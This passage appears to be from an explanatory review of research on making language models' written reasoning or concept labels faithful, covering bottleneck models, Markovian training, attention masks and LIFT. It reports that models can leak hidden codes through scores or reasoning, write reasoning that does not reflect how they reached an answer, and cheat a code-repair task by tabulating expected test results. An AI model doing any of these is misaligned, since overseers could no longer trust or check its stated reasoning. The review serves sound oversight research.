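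They trained the models in three ways. In *independent* training, the second part learns from concept values that people supplied. In *sequential* training, it learns from the scores of an already trained first part. In *joint* training, both parts learn together to minimize the error in the answer plus λ times the error in each concept.

On the x-rays, all three versions of the bottleneck model had slightly smaller errors than a standard model. On the birds, the standard model misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training, 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training.

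Joint training may do better partly because of *leakage*, which happens when a concept score carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose the chemistry grader passes on a probability for each checklist item instead of True or False. A teacher would read 0.91 and 0.92 for item 6 as the same verdict, but joint training could make the second decimal odd for short answers and even for long ones. The mark could then depend on length through the score, even though the direct path is closed.

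The bird results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Sequential training also passes on fine-grained scores, but the first part of the model learned only to predict the attributes, and the final error was 4.4 points higher than with joint training. The joint model may have encoded extra information in its scores. It also predicted the attributes slightly better (3.1% error against 3.4%), which may explain some of the difference. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) cautions that results depend heavily on λ, which was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

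Rounding every score to yes or no removes the decimals, but 112 yes/no answers still leave plenty of room for a code if both parts learn together. Independent training is safer because the second part learns only from values that people assigned, so it can't learn a code. On the birds, independent training was about four points less accurate than joint training.

### Reasoning that an interpreter runs

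A program leaves less room for such ambiguity. In Lyu and colleagues' 2023 method, the model rewrites a question in code or another formal language, and separate software runs the result. Suppose a farmer fills three boxes with 12 eggs each and breaks five. The model writes 3 × 12 − 5, and the interpreter returns 31. If someone changes the 12 to 10, the interpreter returns 25. The interpreter never receives the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the program, and the program's meaning determines the answer. The tool that added up the grader's checklist worked the same way.

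The model still decides how to turn the question into a program. It may misread the question, or work out the answer internally and write a program that only prints 31. The output would depend completely on that program, but the program wouldn't show how the model got the answer. A reader could at least see that the calculation was missing.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, object that Lyu and colleagues mainly treated higher accuracy as a sign of faithfulness instead of measuring faithfulness directly. The higher accuracy suggests that this bottleneck need not reduce accuracy on suitable problems. Swaroop and colleagues also doubt that the method extends to real-world applications, and many questions have no obvious translation into code.

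### Answering from the reasoning alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, built a similar bottleneck with ordinary language. The model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought, with a limit of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. The question then disappears from its input, and the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning. ("Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text.) The reward is

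ln *p*(right answer | new reasoning) − ln *p*₀(right answer | old reasoning)

where *p*₀ and the old reasoning come from the model before training. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 after the new reasoning and had 0.15 after the old, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty for straying from the original model's style is meant to discourage secret codes.

To measure the cost, they trained another version in the same way but left the question visible when the model answered:

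| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Scores fall by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. Perhaps 150 tokens are too few to carry over everything that matters in a long exam question.

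Damaging the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. This largely follows from the design, because with the question hidden the model had only the reasoning to answer from. In the addition task, hiding the question made almost no difference to this effect, probably because both versions needed their written sums.

The reasoning also became more useful to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, as training went on. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wasn't writing in a code only it could read. This is good evidence, but GPT-2 could also benefit from text that just states the answer. The researchers concede that their design makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer but doesn't guarantee that it shows how the model reached it. The model could still have found the answer first and written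 the reasoning afterward, though they consider this unlikely because the model can't solve hard problems while reading them.

That argument is weaker for school science, where the Anthropic assistant of 2023 got 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions right without any reasoning. Cutting text from the start of the reasoning hurt the version with the hidden question 43.9 points more than the other version, while cutting text from the end made a difference of only 6.9 points. This could be because the reasoning opened with the answer, or because it opened by restating the question.

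### Hiding the question with an attention mask

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep the question in the input but block the answer from attending to it. The reasoning tokens can still attend to the question, so their internal values may carry information about it that the words don't express. The researchers count this as influence through the reasoning, though a reader couldn't see it in the text. They report that the mask gives better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deleting the question.

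They also trained the model on three kinds of altered example. One paired the original question with reasoning towards a wrong answer, and that wrong answer was the target. Another added a misleading cue to the question but kept the original reasoning and answer. The third removed the question. Testing the mask and the training separately on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 easy science questions, gave these results:

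| Version | Accuracy | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers that changed when another question replaced the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Training made the answers follow the reasoning more closely when the question pointed to a different answer. But when dots replaced the reasoning, the trained model still gave the same answer 92% of the time, presumably by going back to the question. Only the mask prevented this. The mask's high score isn't surprising, since a model that had to guess among four options would change about 75% of its correct answers.

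On true/false questions, the mask has to leave the statement visible so that the model has something to judge. Replacing the question changed 48.0% of the answers with both the mask and the training, compared with 38.2% for the original model, so the method increased the question's direct effect on the answer in this task.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* applies a similar mask only while reinforcement learning updates the network, so the question is no longer masked when people use the model. In one task, a model repairs faulty code but could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. The paper reports that its methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow a wrong hint.

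### Training on the steps that matter

Swaroop and colleagues leave the question visible and use training alone. Their method, LIFT, scores a step by replacing it and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes:

1. The model answers a question with written reasoning.
2. From a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums, the software finds the group closest in subject to one step, then takes the fact in that group least similar to the step.
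3. The model rewrites this fact in the style of the original step, and the new version takes the step's place.
4. The model writes the rest of the reasoning again from that point.
5. The score is *s* = ln *p*(original answer | original reasoning) − ln *p*(original answer | new reasoning).

A score of 2 means the original answer has become about 7.4 (e²) times less likely. The researchers keep the new reasoning if its score is between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean the model ignored the change and higher scores usually mean the text is incoherent. They then train the model on what comes after the replaced step, giving more weight to text with higher scores. The inserted fact gets no weight, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

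They compared the result with the same models trained only to give correct answers:

| Model and task | Score, ordinary training | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
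| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

Every score rose. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral fell nine points on GSM8K, more than the stated margins of error.

However, an irrelevant fact doesn't imply any particular answer, so a model that is merely easier to confuse would also score higher. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic style of dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the facts that funerals are somber and usually involve no dancing. Here, training made the model more dependent on its reasoning but also less robust. Before training, replacing a step had no effect on the model's confidence in its correct answer. After training, the same replacement made that answer about 20 times less likely, although the question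 still contained all the facts.

Training for accuracy seems to work against training for dependence. For the highest-scoring texts, the researchers append the correct answer after the disrupted reasoning, which teaches the model to be right despite what it has just written. Without these answers in the training, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 39.2%.

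### Whether one kind of edit carries over to another

LIFT's gains carried over to two related tests, one in which the researchers replaced a step but kept the later ones, and one in which they cut the reasoning short.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write several chains of thought for each question. They scored the chains with one faithfulness test, trained each model towards the best-scoring chain, and then checked the model on other tests. Four of the tests altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these four improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About 36 of 72 would improve by chance if training had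 no effect on the other tests, so the benefit carried over only partly.

A faithful answer should change when a mistake is inserted into the reasoning but stay the same when the reasoning is paraphrased. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase result worse in 8 of 12 cases, so some of these models may have become sensitive to any change in the text. Sun and colleagues also combined models that they had trained on different tests. One combination raised the score on the test that cuts the reasoning short from 0.12 to 0.38, but did worse on paraphrases than the original model.

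In a fifth test, researchers change the model instead of the text. They train it to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. Training models to do better on this test also improved results on tests of the written reasoning in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, which makes this test a more reliable training target.

### Obeying a label without writing a truer one

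Training on edited labels makes the answer depend more on the label, but it doesn't by itself make the label more accurate. Suppose a grader's checklist implies the right mark for 60% of students, while reading the work directly gives the right mark for 80%. If the grader follows its checklist 70% of the time and otherwise reads the work directly, its accuracy is about 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%. Training it to follow the checklist every time lowers its accuracy to 60%, although its marks now depend completely on the checklist. Preference training on edited labels and Paul and colleagues' FRODO could both lower accuracy in this way if nothing else in the training makes the labels more accurate.

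A model whose answer depends more on its stated reasoning is also less likely to recover from a false step in that reasoning. Wang and colleagues limit one part of this problem by training the model only on the answers that follow the reasoning they altered, so it doesn't learn to write false steps. LIFT, however, trains the model on reasoning that continues from an irrelevant fact.

Developers can add a separate reward for better labels, such as the reward for sufficient image crops, but they would still have to test whether the answer depends on the label. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with their method could appear more faithful than it is, and advise using it in safety-critical work only with human review or an independent test.
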